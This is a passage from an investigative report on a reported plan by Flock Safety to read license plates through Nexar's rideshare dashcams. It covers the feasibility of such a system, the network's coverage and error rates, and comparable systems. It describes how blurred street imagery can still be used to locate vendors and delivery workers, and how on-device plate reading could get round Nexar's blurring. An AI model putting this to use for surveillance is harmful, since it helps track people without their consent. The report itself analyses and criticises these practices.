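The hacker also got into Nexar's internal collaboration software, through an old account without two-factor authentication, and took the list of organizations with access to Nexar's data. Flock's entry listed "All" as the product and "Worldwide" as the location.

Fernandez-Ruiz's reply that Flock saw only blurred CityStream data doesn't quite match the list, since "All" would presumably include Virtual Cam. But Nexar says it anonymizes Virtual Cam images too, so the mismatch isn't evidence that Flock saw readable plates. "All" may just have been the default for a large prospective customer.

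The list also named Lyft, which did not respond to Cox. Lyft works on self-driving technology and maps, so it has an obvious reason to want road images. In *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery*, Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) note that Lyft had recently gained access to 200 million miles of driving footage. They don't name the supplier, but Nexar advertised the same figure as a month's driving. Lyft may therefore have been a customer for images from its own drivers' dashcams, though none of this suggests that it knew about Flock's plans.

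The list included several government bodies, among them Los Angeles, Austin and the New York Police Department, which was listed as having access to Virtual Cam. The department told Cox that it had no formal relationship or contract with Nexar and hadn't bought any data, but it didn't answer when he asked about an informal relationship or an evaluation. Another entry, "IDF", was listed as having access to data inside Israel, but Fernandez-Ruiz denied that Nexar works with the Israel Defense Forces. Apple said it had never entered a partnership with Nexar, so some entries may only reflect an account that Nexar opened or a contact that it recorded.

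### What blurring leaves visible

Police could learn something from Flock's images even if Flock saw only blurred ones. Franchi and colleagues tested this on 25,232,608 images of New York City from 2023, which Nexar gave them for research. They played the role of an authority trying to find certain groups of people. They chose street vendors and delivery workers because many are immigrants and both groups have faced police crackdowns.

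To find the vendors, the researchers first asked an AI model that can answer questions about pictures whether each of 500,000 random images contained a food truck. People checked the positive answers, and the researchers used the results to train a smaller, faster model. Labelling took four hours and training took 44. The finished model processed all 25 million images in 36 hours on one graphics processor and marked 196,183 as showing food trucks.

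The researchers then compared these detections with the city's records of food-truck violations. When they used only the model's more confident detections, the median distance from a violation to the nearest detection was 127 feet. About 90% of those detections were correct, but the model missed half of the trucks at that stricter setting.

The 127-foot figure is less impressive than it sounds because food trucks return to the same busy corners, so a detection near a violation could easily show a different truck on a different day. The speed and low cost are more worrying. A small team mapped food trucks across the city in under four days of labelling and computing time, and a police department could do the same.

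To find delivery workers, the team skipped the training and prompted the first model to look for cyclists with a box on their back. About 70% of the positive results were correct in a sample of 500. That accuracy is too low for issuing fines, but good enough for the map the researchers also made of where delivery workers gather at lunchtime.

Nexar does more than most companies to prevent this, since it blurs pedestrians' whole bodies, not just their faces. Franchi and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that colors left in the blurred area and objects around it still revealed information about people. In one image, these clues were enough to recognize a farmers' market. Cox gives the example of a blurred figure who could still be recognized as a New York police officer by their high-visibility vest.

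The study did not try to identify individuals, but there is some reason to think this would also be possible. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier research in which blurred people could be re-identified by their clothing, accessories and nearby objects. It is unclear how well this would work on Nexar's images, where the whole body is blurred.

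Nexar blurs a car's plate but leaves the rest of the vehicle visible. Flock's software can already search for cars by their appearance, and it could probably do some of this with Nexar's blurred images, each of which has a time and place attached. A detective couldn't look up an owner that way, but might find a distinctive car and then get its plate from a fixed Flock camera nearby. There's no evidence that Flock tried this during its evaluation, but the possibility makes blurring less reassuring for cars than Fernandez-Ruiz suggested when he called the data "unidentifiable".

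Franchi and colleagues recommend limiting who gets the data and why. They don't recommend blurring everything, because that would ruin the images for legitimate uses such as planning crosswalks. Under their proposal, companies like Nexar would share images only for a stated purpose, after assessing the privacy risks, and would keep a record of each use. Nexar's policy has no rules this strict for blurred images.

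### The merger with Nauto

Nexar's network will probably soon include far more commercial vehicles. On July 1, 2026, Nexar agreed to merge with Nauto, which makes AI safety systems for commercial fleets. Nauto (2026) said in the announcement that more than 1,000 fleets use its technology and that the two companies together record over 300 million miles a month. Nexar records about 100 million of those, so Nauto's vehicles would supply roughly twice as many miles as Nexar's.

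Nexar's chief executive, Zach Greenberger, is to run the combined company, and Nauto's founder, Stefan Heck, will chair the board. When the companies announced the deal, it still had to meet the usual closing conditions. In mid-September, Automotive Fleet's *Nexar-Nauto Merger Aims to Give Fleets Better Safety Intelligence* (2026) described it as agreed but not complete.

The companies promise to anonymize the combined data. They haven't said whether Nexar's public commitments on police and tracking will apply to Nauto's cameras. Under its privacy policy, Nexar can pass personal data to the other party in a merger, and it has to notify users only if it believes the change might materially affect their data.

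## How would dashcams read plates, and how much would they see?

Neither Flock nor Nexar has published a technical design for reading plates from dashcams. The best guides to how it would have worked are research on similar systems and a plate reader that Nexar once ran. Both suggest the plan was technically feasible. The dashcams would have reached many streets and parking lots that Flock's pole-mounted cameras don't, but the average dashcam would have read far fewer plates than a pole-mounted camera, and the whole network couldn't have followed a moving car in real time.

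### Nexar's first plate reader

MIT Technology Review's *Bad Drivers Are About to Be Outed by a Dashcam App* (2016) describes a free iPhone app from Nexar that gathered the plate numbers of passing cars and used them to give each car a driving score. The app showed the plates of nearby cars along the top of the phone's screen, so the driver could tap to report someone for running a red light. Nexar planned to warn users when they came near a car with a bad score.

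The app also recorded cars that nobody had reported. CBS News described a database with the plates of all the cars the app detected, and Digital Trends reported that the app sent a car's plate and movements to Nexar's cloud. Shir said at the time that Nexar had no interest in where people were coming from or going, but a plate with a time and place is the same information that police plate readers store.

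By then, users had driven 5 million miles with the app, and Nexar had a record of more than 7 million cars, supposedly including 45% of the vehicles registered in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Engineers Garage's *An app that aims to rate every driver on the globe*. These are Nexar's own figures, but they strongly suggest that it would not have had to invent anything for Flock.

### In the camera or on a server

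The dashcam could read plates itself and upload only the text, or it could upload video for a server to read. Reading plates on the dashcam has a strong advantage because text is much smaller than video.

The average Nexar camera records about 286 miles a month, or 11.4 hours of driving at 25 miles an hour. At 5 megabits a second, a modest rate for high-definition video, each camera would produce about 26 gigabytes a month and the whole network about 9 petabytes. Five months of that video would equal the 45 petabytes of driving data that Nexar says it has analyzed in total. A plate number with a time, a location and a camera ID fits in about 200 bytes, so even at 50 plates a mile, each camera would upload only about 3 megabytes of text a month.

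Computing power would be less of a problem on a server. Franchi and colleagues ran their food-truck detector on 192 images a second with one graphics processor. At that speed, about 30 processors could check one frame from every second of driving in Nexar's network. Plate reading has more steps and needs more frames, so it would take more processors, but a company of Flock's size could afford them.

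A camera that read plates itself and had a cellular connection could report a plate within seconds. Video takes longer to upload, and cameras without a cellular plan might not send it until the driver got home. This delay wouldn't matter much for searches of past movements, but it could make an alert about a stolen car useless.

Either design would have had to get around Nexar's blurring. Reading each plate in the camera just before blurring it would probably have been the smaller change, since Nexar wouldn't have had to give Flock any unblurred video.

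Dashcams have weak processors, but reading a plate doesn't take much computing power once the camera has found it. *LPTR-AFLNet* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2.7-megabyte plate-reading model that handled 33 plates a second on an old desktop processor without a graphics card. A dashcam chip would be slower, but it could skip most frames because the same car usually stays in view for a while.

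If dashcams uploaded only text, an officer would have no picture to check when a read was doubtful. A compromise would be to upload a small image of each car with the text. At 20 kilobytes an image and 50 plates a mile, that would be under 300 megabytes per camera a month, or about 1% of the full video. It therefore seems most likely that the dashcams would read plates on the device and upload a small picture with the text, although there is no evidence that the companies ever chose a design.

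They could also have sent the hotlist to the cameras and had them report only matches. That would have been much better for privacy, but it would have put a list of wanted plates inside hundreds of thousands of private cars, and it wouldn't have supported searches of past movements.

### From a video frame to a match

A plate reader has to find the plate in the picture, read its characters, attach a time and place, and compare the result with a hotlist. In *PatrolVision*, Singhal and Singhal (2025) built and tested the first two steps for dashcams on police cars, using footage they had recorded in Singapore in 2017.

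The detector drew boxes around possible plates, and 86% of the boxes contained one. The system then threw out any plate less than 50 pixels high or wide, because even people had trouble reading those. A second network recognized the characters in the remaining plates. Finally, the software used the fixed format of Singapore's plates to correct likely mistakes, such as changing a "5" to an "S" where only a letter could appear.

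The system got every character right on 67% of the plates that were large enough to read, and on 89% allowing one wrong character. Singhal and Singhal labelled 5,656 plates in total and classified 2,068 of them as unrecognizable. If the 67% applies to all the others, the system could read about 42% of the labelled plates from a single frame.

Other recent results with moving cameras are similar or worse. Xu and colleagues tested their model on Chinese video in which the camera, the other car or both were moving. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) adapted a general-purpose text reader to plates and tested it on Brazilian footage from phones and a GoPro.

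| Test | Camera | Other cars | Whole plate correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Still | Moving | 80% |
| Xu and colleagues | Moving | Still | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Moving | Moving | 68% |
| Singhal and Singhal | Dashcam | Mixed traffic | 67% |
| *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* | Moving | Moving | 47% |

Xu and colleagues' model read 99.7% of plates correctly on the clearest pictures from another Chinese dataset, so the main weakness is the pictures rather than the model. The pictures can be poor for several reasons.

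The dashcam car's motion can smear the image of a plate. At 30 miles an hour, the car moves about 5 inches during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which is more than the width of any character on a plate. The camera can use a much shorter exposure in bright sun, but not at night. The smear is worst for parked cars at the side of the road and smallest for a car directly ahead moving at the same speed.

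A dashcam films many plates from the side, which makes the characters look squeezed together. Xu and colleagues added a step that straightens the image of the plate before reading it. On video of stationary cars filmed from a moving camera, this step alone raised a basic model's accuracy from 41% to 58%.

*Real-Time Automatic License Plate Recognition Using YOLOv8* (2026) notes that plate readers work best at fixed sites with their own infrared lights, such as toll gantries. A dashcam records through a windshield, with reflections and oncoming headlights, and usually has no light of its own aimed at plates.

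Dashcams have wide lenses, so each plate takes up very little of the picture. A 120-degree lens captures a scene about 3.5 times as wide as its distance from the camera. An American plate is a foot wide, so it would be less than 50 pixels wide beyond about 7 feet in an image 1,280 pixels across, and beyond about 22 feet in a 4K image. Real lenses often capture more detail at the center, so the true distances are probably somewhat longer. *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data* (Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) used Nexar images from 2020 that were exactly 1,280 pixels wide. Many of the plates in them would have been too small to read even without blurring.

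Flock would probably have done better than the figures in the table, because much of the test footage is old and plates are harder to read from single frames than from video. A video system can track a car and combine several frames, which helps when blur or a passing truck spoils only one of them. *Efficient License Plate Recognition in Videos Using Visual Rhythm* (2025) describes this as common practice.

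Parsa and Li (2025), in *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild*, instead pick out the sharpest frames and give them to a large AI model, though such a model would have to run on a server. Flock also has a huge number of American plates to train on, while the tests above used plates from Singapore, China and Brazil. But American plates come in many designs with no common format, so Singapore's method of correcting letters and digits by position would help less.

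After reading a plate, the dashcam would attach its own location, not the location of the car it passed. Ordinary GPS is off by 5 to 50 meters, according to Engineers Garage. That's good enough to place a car in a neighborhood, but a 50-meter error could put it on the next street or in someone else's driveway. By contrast, Flock knows exactly where its pole-mounted cameras are and which way each one points.

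### Where the cameras would go

A fixed camera reads nearly every car that passes it but misses a car that stays parked around the corner. Dashcams would go down side streets and past driveways, and Carscoops points out that rideshare trips also lead to airports, grocery stores and apartment complexes. Nexar already sells a map of free curb spaces, so its cameras clearly film rows of parked cars.

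Dashcams pass a given place at no set time, so the lack of a dashcam read is almost no evidence that a car wasn't there. By contrast, if a fixed camera on the only road out of town hasn't read a car's plate, that is some evidence that the car didn't leave.

O'Keeffe, Anjomshoaa and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets*, worked out how much of a city such a fleet covers. They imagined taxis with sensors for things like air pollution, and counted a stretch of street as covered if at least one of those taxis drove along it during the day. In slightly simplified notation, their formula for the average share of streets covered is:

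$$C \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^{m}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of street segments, and $p_i$ is the share of all taxi traffic that uses segment $i$. The exponent $m$ is the number of movements in a day, which is the number of taxis with sensors times the average number of segments each one drives. The chance that one movement misses segment $i$ is $(1-p_i)$, so the chance that they all miss it is $(1-p_i)^m$. The bracket is therefore the chance of at least one visit, and the formula averages this over all segments.

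If ten taxis each drive 1,000 street segments, they make 10,000 movements in total. A busy segment that averages one in every thousand movements will almost certainly be visited, while a quiet one that averages one in every million has only a 1% chance. A few taxis can therefore cover the popular streets quickly, but even a large fleet has trouble reaching the rest.

O'Keeffe and colleagues found that the formula fit taxi records from nine cities well. Ten randomly chosen taxis covered a third of Manhattan's street segments in a day. In the cities where the team could count individual taxis, about 5% of the fleet covered half the segments, but covering 80% took about 65% of the fleet. These figures exclude streets that no taxi in the data used.

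Nexar's own images from New York show a similar pattern over a longer period. Franchi and colleagues used nearly 25 million of them, which they describe as coming from rideshare drivers, to measure where police cars were most common. The 20.8 million images from October 4 to November 15, 2020 covered 88% of the city's roads and 99.6% of its census block groups, the small areas the Census Bureau uses for statistics. An earlier batch had no images from Queens, the Bronx or Staten Island, and too many from Thursday nights. The researchers had only the images Nexar chose to give them, so the full network may have covered more.

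New York is probably close to the best case for rideshare dashcam coverage. *Fingerprinting New York City's Scaffolding Problem* (2024) notes that coverage is proportional to how popular ridesharing is in an area, so a rural county in Georgia would have far less.

Later research has mostly confirmed that ordinary trips leave gaps. *Internalizing sensing externality via matching and pricing for drive-by sensing taxi fleets* (2024) summarizes earlier work finding that about 500 taxis can cover 90% of San Francisco's road segments, though coverage varies by place and time. *Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026) treats persistent blind spots as a basic problem for fleets that collect data only on their normal trips. Flock couldn't have filled these gaps without paying drivers to take detours.

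### How many reads a month?

Nobody has published how many plates Nexar's cameras could read, but a rough estimate is possible. It has two inputs:

- **Miles driven:** 100 million a month, which is Nexar's figure for 2026.
- **Plates read per mile:** 10 to 50, which is an assumption. A car on a highway moves with the traffic and passes few new plates, while a car on a city street may pass hundreds of parked ones.

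The result is 1 to 5 billion reads a month.

The 2016 app recorded 7 million cars in 5 million miles, or 1.4 per mile. That figure seems to count each car only once, so the number of plate reads must have been higher, and cameras and software have improved since then. Even so, it's a reason to take the bottom of the range more seriously than the top. Georgia and many other states also don't require front plates, so dashcams there would miss most oncoming cars.

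For comparison, Flock says its network scans more than 20 billion vehicles a month, according to the Wikipedia text on The Washington Times' *Flock Safety* page. Boing Boing's *License plate cameras scan 20 billion vehicles a month* gives about the same total for more than 100,000 plate readers, most but not all of them Flock's. The table uses SlashGear's estimate of 110,000 Flock cameras. With fewer cameras, the average per camera would be higher.

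| Network | Reads a month | Cameras | Reads per camera a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar, 1.4 plates a mile | 140 million | 350,000 | 400 |
| Nexar, 10 plates a mile | 1 billion | 350,000 | 2,900 |
| Nexar, 50 plates a mile | 5 billion | 350,000 | 14,300 |
| Flock's fixed cameras | 20 billion | 110,000 | 182,000 |

If a dashcam reads 10 to 50 plates a mile, a fixed camera makes 13 to 64 times as many reads as the average dashcam. Adding 350,000 dashcams would therefore have given Flock about four times as many cameras but only 5% to 25% more reads, so Tom's Guide exaggerates when it writes that Flock's coverage "would have exploded". But many of the extra reads would have come from places without a fixed camera, which makes them more valuable than their number suggests.

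The gap exists mainly because the average Nexar car is on the road for only about 23 minutes a day. At 25 miles an hour, a dashcam that reads 10 plates a mile makes 250 reads an hour, almost the same number as a Flock pole. At that speed and 10 to 50 plates a mile, an Uber driver who works 20 hours a week might collect roughly 22,000 to 108,000 reads a month. That may be why Flock emphasized rideshare and delivery drivers in the presentation, even though most of Nexar's customers are probably neither.

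The merger with Nauto could triple the mileage and the number of plate reads. The increase in the United States would be smaller, because the combined miles come from more than 50 countries, according to AutoTechInsight's *Nexar to merge with Nauto to enhance real-world driving intelligence*.

### Wrong reads

If 1% of the reads were wrong, which is also an assumption, the network would produce 10 to 50 million wrong reads a month. The software in the studies above had a much higher error rate on single frames, but a commercial system can discard low-confidence reads. Flock would have had to choose between missing more plates and storing more wrong reads.

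Most wrong reads would not cause an alert, because few plates are on a hotlist. A state whose plates have three letters followed by four digits has about 176 million possible combinations. If 20,000 of them are on a hotlist, a random wrong read has about a 1 in 8,800 chance of matching one. With 10 to 50 million wrong reads a month, that would mean roughly 1,100 to 5,700 false matches a month nationwide.

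Real mistakes aren't random, however. Software tends to confuse characters that look alike, such as "8" and "B", and states issue plates in sequence, so a wrong read is often the plate number of a real car. If only a tenth of the combinations are in use and every wrong read produces one of them, there would be ten times as many false matches, or 11,000 to 57,000. Many of these could be removed by checking the car's make and color against the hotlist, or by having an officer look at the picture if the dashcam had sent one.

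Wrong reads could do a different kind of harm in searches of past movements. A wrong read that matches no hotlist still goes into the database, where it can place a car on a street it never visited. Nobody has reason to check that read until a detective searches for the plate, perhaps weeks later. By then Flock may have no other read that shows where the car was.

### Could police follow a car in real time?

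Carscoops suggests that moving cameras could let the network "track traffic almost anywhere". Nexar encourages this impression by claiming that most incidents on major US roads are likely within range of one of its cameras "at any given time". It also says the cameras cover 98% of US highway miles, while in a press release it claims 94% of US roads.

Nexar's mileage doesn't support the claim about coverage at any given time. At 25 miles an hour, 100 million miles a month is 4 million hours of driving. Spread over the month's 720 hours, that averages about 5,600 Nexar cars on the road at once. The United States has roughly 4 million miles of public roads, so that is about one moving camera for every 700 miles. Even with three times as many during the day, and most of them on busy roads, the great majority of incidents would happen far from any Nexar camera. The coverage figures may well be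 true over weeks or months, but Nexar doesn't say what period they cover.

The dashcams would also rarely read any particular car. The country has around 290 million registered vehicles, so 1 to 5 billion reads a month would mean 3 to 17 per vehicle, or one every two to nine days. Flock's fixed cameras average about 69 reads per vehicle a month. The number of dashcam reads would vary by location, from many more for a car parked on a busy Manhattan street to possibly none for one in a rural garage.

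Dense cities would be better covered, but not enough to follow someone. *A survey of urban drive-by sensing* (2023) cites an estimate that it would take 1,700 taxis in Beijing, or 1,900 in Shanghai, to visit half of the city's map squares within an hour. Nexar's average of 5,600 moving cars would be enough to cover about three cities at that level and nowhere else. Even a dashcam that visited the right square could miss the car, because it has to pass close to it. *Enhancing Urban Sensing Utility with Sensor-enabled Vehicles and Easily Accessible Data* (2025) notes that the same fleet can cover much less area if it has to visit each place more often.

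Nexar estimated in 2016 that if 1% of drivers used its app regularly, they would record 99% of a city's cars in a month. Today's 350,000 cameras would be about 0.15% of American drivers.

Police could have received occasional real-time alerts that a wanted car had just been at a certain place. A moving car's location would be out of date within minutes, but a parked car's could stay useful for hours, so dashcams would have added most to Flock's network by finding parked cars. Fixed cameras can show that a stolen car took a particular exit, but a passing dashcam might record it parked outside an apartment building. Plate reads collected over several months could also show where a person who isn't suspected of anything usually spends the night.

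## Which moving plate readers do police already use?

American police already collect license plate reads from moving patrol cars. They can also search reads from the cars of repossession agents, who take back vehicles when borrowers stop paying. Flock therefore wouldn't have been the first company to put plate readers in moving cars or to get reads from private drivers. The more unusual part of its plan was using dashcams in Uber and Lyft cars.

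### Patrol cars

In the simplest arrangement, police put a plate reader in a patrol car to read other cars' plates as the officer drives. Vendors now build plate readers into the dashcams that film traffic stops.

Motorola Solutions, a large police supplier, added plate reading to a patrol-car video system that it had already shipped to more than 3,500 agencies worldwide (Motorola Solutions, 2020). Agencies with a suitable camera could use plate reading immediately, and software on the patrol car's computer checked for wanted plates. Flock would have needed Nexar to add plate reading to private dashcams in much the same way.

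Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, began shipping a plate-reading dashcam system called Fleet 3 in 2021. Axon (2021) promised up to eight times as many reads as traditional systems for the same money. The camera covers three lanes of traffic, according to Axon's product page.

The department pays the vendor for these systems and controls the reads. Motorola's search software shows where else a plate has been and estimates the address and time of day at which police are most likely to find the car. It can also identify other cars that often travel with that one. Motorola Solutions' 2021 brochure, *Vigilant PlateSearch*, advertised more than 35 billion records from police and businesses. Each agency decides how long to keep its own records. Motorola Solutions told Kentucky legislators that it shares none of a department's data by default.

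Another brochure, Motorola Solutions' *Vigilant VehicleManager*, gives a total of 100.1 million reads a day, or about 3 billion a month. Even with fixed cameras included, that is about 15% of the 20 billion a month that Flock reports.

Flock's own technology has been in patrol cars too. Axon, an early investor in Flock, equipped Fleet 3 with Flock's software for recognizing cars by their appearance. Police Magazine described the partnership as a way for departments to combine Flock's fixed cameras with Axon's mobile ones.

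The partnership broke down in January 2025. In Flock Safety's *Axon Plans to Sever APIs With Flock* (2025), Langley called this a surprise decision by Axon and said its executives weren't returning calls. Axon planned to stop supporting new joint customers on July 24, 2025, and Langley didn't know to what extent it would keep supporting existing ones.

That is only Flock's account. Stanley and Yu (2026), in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, suggest that the split may have been inevitable. Both companies now sell plate readers, drones and 911 services, and each wants to supply a police department's main software.

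Flock wrote the presentation the month after Axon's July deadline. Losing Axon gave Flock a reason to look for other moving cameras, though there's no direct evidence that this led it to Nexar.

Flock doesn't seem to have found a replacement. Jalopnik's *As Repossessions Rise, License Plate Readers Aren't Just For Cops Anymore* reported in August 2026 that Flock did not offer mobile cameras. Flock does sell a plate reader on a trailer, introduced in its *Deploy Smarter, Respond Faster* (2025), but police tow the trailer to a site and leave it there. Flock Safety (2024) also announced a partnership with Getac, whose in-car devices send GPS and other data to Flock's software. The announcement doesn't mention reading plates from the cars.

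Axon and Motorola still sell mobile readers. Virginia's 2025 list of approved products, the Department of General Services' *Automatic License Plate Recognition Systems*, includes both companies' mobile readers. A city that drops Flock may end up with more moving readers than before. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* found that a handful of cities had switched directly from Flock to Axon, which sells cameras for patrol cars as well as streetlamps.

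### Repossession agents' cars

Digital Recognition Network (DRN) is the closest precedent for the Nexar plan, because private drivers collect its plate reads and police can search them. DRN's cameras alert a repossession agent when they read the plate of a car that a lender wants back. They also photograph every other car the agent passes and upload the plate, time and location to DRN's database.

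The agents buy the cameras themselves. A set of four cost $15,000 in 2019, when Cox investigated DRN for Vice's *This Company Built a Private Surveillance Network. We Tracked Someone With It*. More than 600 "affiliates" were then collecting reads for DRN in return for a monthly bonus. DRN's *New Revenue Share Program Offers Affiliates Simplicity, Consistency and Opportunity* describes a scheme, started in 2023, that pays agents more if they scan more plates, plus up to $55 for each repossession.

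Fitting 350,000 cars with DRN's cameras would have cost more than $5 billion at the 2019 price. Flock could avoid that expense by using existing dashcams.

DRN's agents also choose their routes differently from rideshare drivers. They look for particular cars near the owners' homes, workplaces and other addresses from credit reports. Jalopnik describes a video in which agents admit to favoring low-income neighborhoods, where they expect to find more people behind on their loans. As a result, DRN's database probably contains more plate reads from those neighborhoods, including the plates of people who have never missed a payment.

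Cox tested the system by having a private investigator look up the plate of someone who had agreed to be tracked. The search returned dozens of sightings over several years, each with a photo, time and GPS coordinates. The sightings showed the car outside its owner's house, elsewhere in the same city, and in another state on a family visit. Some were only a few weeks old. The owner confirmed that the photos were of the right car and called the results "creepy".

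The test covered only one car, and DRN will have far fewer reads of some others. But it shows how much police could learn from occasional reads if a company keeps them for years. A dashcam that passed a house once a month would reveal little under the 30-day default retention period that Flock had when it wrote the presentation, but a lot over five years.

DRN's software labels daytime sighting locations as a probable workplace and those between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. as a probable home.

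Private investigators, insurers and lenders can all use the database. In 2019, a search cost $20, and customers could pay $70 for an alert the next time a camera recorded a particular car. More than 1,000 accounts had access, and several people could share one account. Under DRN's contract, a customer suspected of misusing the data had 30 days to fix the problem before DRN could cut off access.

Police get DRN's reads through its sister company, Vigilant Solutions. When it announced a deal with another supplier of commercial plate data, Vigilant Solutions (2015) told police customers they would have access to well over 3 billion records. So police were already searching privately gathered reads a decade before Flock's presentation.

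Motorola later bought the parent of both companies for $445 million, according to Auto Remarketing's *DRN parent company sold for $445M*. Jalopnik reports that private users still can't search the plate reads that police collect, so the data goes only from private users to police.

Federal agents have also shown interest in Motorola's data. 404 Media's *The FBI Wants to Buy Nationwide Access to License Plate Readers* mentions that ICE invited its staff to demonstrations of a Motorola app. The app lets an officer scan a plate and search billions of records to see where else the car has been.

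DRN's *License Plate Recognition (LPR) Cameras & Data* now advertises more than 500 million plates scanned a month. If Nexar's cameras had read 1 to 5 billion, as estimated above, that would have been 2 to 10 times DRN's total. At the rate of Nexar's 2016 app, though, they would have read fewer plates than DRN.

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, raised the idea of using rideshare drivers as a warning years before Flock's presentation. In *A Gig Surveillance Economy*, she took DRN as the model and asked why nobody had given plate readers to Uber and DoorDash drivers, who were already everywhere. She noted that software costing less than $100 could turn almost any internet-connected camera into a plate reader.

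Joh expected companies to recruit drivers by paying them, much as DRN does. GearCrushers' *This Company Is Turning Surveillance And Auto Repos Into A Gig Economy* noted that almost anyone with a few thousand dollars can buy DRN's cameras and earn money from them, so an Uber driver could perhaps already do this. But the driver would have to buy special equipment and know what it was for.

### School buses

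BusPatrol has cameras on more than 40,000 school buses and reportedly wants to turn the cameras into plate readers. They currently record drivers who illegally pass a bus while its stop sign is out. BusPatrol sends the footage to local police, who decide whether to fine the driver.

BusPatrol gets a share of the money from tickets. In Montgomery County, Maryland, it has issued more than 375,000 tickets worth $92 million, according to Axios' *The latest in the automated traffic camera wars* (2026).

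In May 2026, 404 Media's *‘BusPatrol’ Put AI Cameras in Tens of Thousands of School Buses* revealed a much broader plan, citing leaked documents and a source who knew about it. The buses would read the plate of every vehicle they passed, and police could search the results. BusPatrol had already taken steps to share the data with Axon. Its staff knew that people would worry about ICE using the data, but thought appealing to children's safety would help sell the idea.

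The plan had reached a trial on one bus. Reason's *Leaked Plans Show School Buses Could Become Roaming Surveillance Vehicles* (2026) adds that BusPatrol wanted plate readers on 100 buses, about 0.25% of its fleet, by the end of June. 404 Media's source said a new investor was pushing the company to find other ways to make money.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that those 100 buses ever got plate readers, so The Next Web was wrong, or at least premature, to write that a similar arrangement with BusPatrol "has already been deployed".

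BusPatrol says its cameras are nothing like Flock's. According to its undated statement *Privacy, Security, and School Bus Safety*, the company records only when a bus has stopped with its sign out, local governments own the data, and police see only the evidence for each suspected violation. This may accurately describe its normal service, but the statement doesn't mention the trial or rule out a second product, so it doesn't deny what 404 Media reported.

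Towns are still signing up with BusPatrol. Insurance Journal's *Connecticut Towns Installing License Plate Reading Cameras on School Buses* (2026) reported in September that more than half a dozen towns in the state had contracts with the company. Despite the headline, the article describes cameras that catch drivers passing stopped buses, so it isn't evidence that the broader plan has gone ahead.

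### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis film the street constantly, but police have to ask the company for footage. The cars use as many as 29 cameras to drive themselves. Waymo owns the cars and the cameras, so it doesn't have to persuade or pay drivers to carry them.

Los Angeles police obtained video from a Waymo taxi after a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reported that the police posted a short clip on YouTube and asked the public to help identify the driver. They already knew when and where the crash happened, and needed to find out whether a Waymo had filmed it.

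Waymo's public privacy policy doesn't describe any service that would let police search by plate number. Its cars have good cameras and powerful computers, so they could probably collect the data. The difference is mostly in what Waymo chooses to do.

Waymo also reviews each request. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said it will challenge, limit or reject demands that lack a valid legal basis, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You’re Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*. It's hard to check how often Waymo does this, because the nearly 290,000 government requests in Google's transparency report for the first half of 2025 also cover Google's other services.

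Waymo's privacy policy gives the company more freedom than Mawakana's statement suggests, because it also lets Waymo disclose personal information to protect its own or other people's safety, rights or property, as far as the law allows.

In July 2026, Waymo disabled a taxi in San Mateo, California, and reported two 15-year-old passengers to the police without being asked, according to NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026). Police alleged that the teenagers had been drinking and firing toy guns from the car. Waymo can therefore act on what its cameras record inside a taxi, but that is very different from giving police a searchable history of every car outside.

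### How Flock uses other people's cameras

Flock has long promoted privately bought cameras to police. In 2020, Langley told a police audience that working with Flock on public outreach would lead to "more cameras at no cost to you", as Stanley reported. Shoppers may not realize that a store or mall shares its plate reads with police, but the business knows it bought a plate reader.

Flock also has a product that adds plate reading to security cameras a customer already owns, according to its product list. That is technically close to the Nexar plan, since only the software changes. But the security cameras' owner asks Flock for the service, while Nexar would have made the arrangement with Flock on behalf of its own customers, the drivers.

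Flock's cancelled deal with Ring was closer to Waymo's handling of footage than to a plate reader. Each resident could have refused a police request, and Flock would have received specific clips rather than a continuous record of every car that passed the house.

### What was new about the Nexar plan?

The table compares the main systems. Its last row assumes that Flock wanted to read plates from Nexar's dashcams and let police search them, which is likely but not certain.

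| System | Who drives | Who chose the camera | Pay for collecting | What police can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon and Motorola patrol cars | Officers | Police department | Normal salary | Searchable reads |
| DRN | Repossession agents | The agents | Bonus based on scans | Searchable reads, kept for years |
| BusPatrol now | Bus drivers | Local government or school district | Company gets a share of fines | Footage of suspected violations |
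| BusPatrol's reported plan | Bus drivers | Local government or school district | Unknown | Searchable reads |
| Waymo | Nobody | Waymo | None | Footage on request |
| Nexar plan | Mostly ordinary motorists | The motorists, for their own protection | None known | Searchable reads |

No earlier system in the table would have supplied police with a continuous stream of plate reads from ordinary motorists who had bought their cameras for something else. BusPatrol's plan would also repurpose existing cameras, but it became public nine months after Flock wrote the presentation, and the cameras are on buses that serve public schools.

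Nexar's 2016 app comes closest to Flock's plan, but its users could see on their phones that it was reading plates. Flock would have collected the same kind of data from dashcams that people had bought in case of a crash, and made it available to police.

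## Would drivers, passengers and the ride companies have known?

Drivers, passengers and the ride companies probably wouldn't have known unless Nexar or Flock had decided to tell them. Most Nexar drivers who shared data had agreed to share blurred pictures of the road, which is very different from reading plates for police. Nexar could have tried to extend that agreement with a notice that few people would read. Nexar and Flock don't seem to have needed permission from Uber or Lyft. Passengers might have known that the car had a camera, but not that it was reading plates.

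### What drivers had agreed to

An Uber driver who bought a Nexar dashcam in April 2024 and left data sharing on would have accepted the privacy policy that took effect on March 20, 2024. That policy still applied when Flock wrote the presentation.

Under that policy, Nexar used her blurred road images on the basis of "Consent (opt-out)", so she agreed by leaving sharing on. If the camera had read the plates first and uploaded them as text, Nexar would have collected the information it had told her it was removing.

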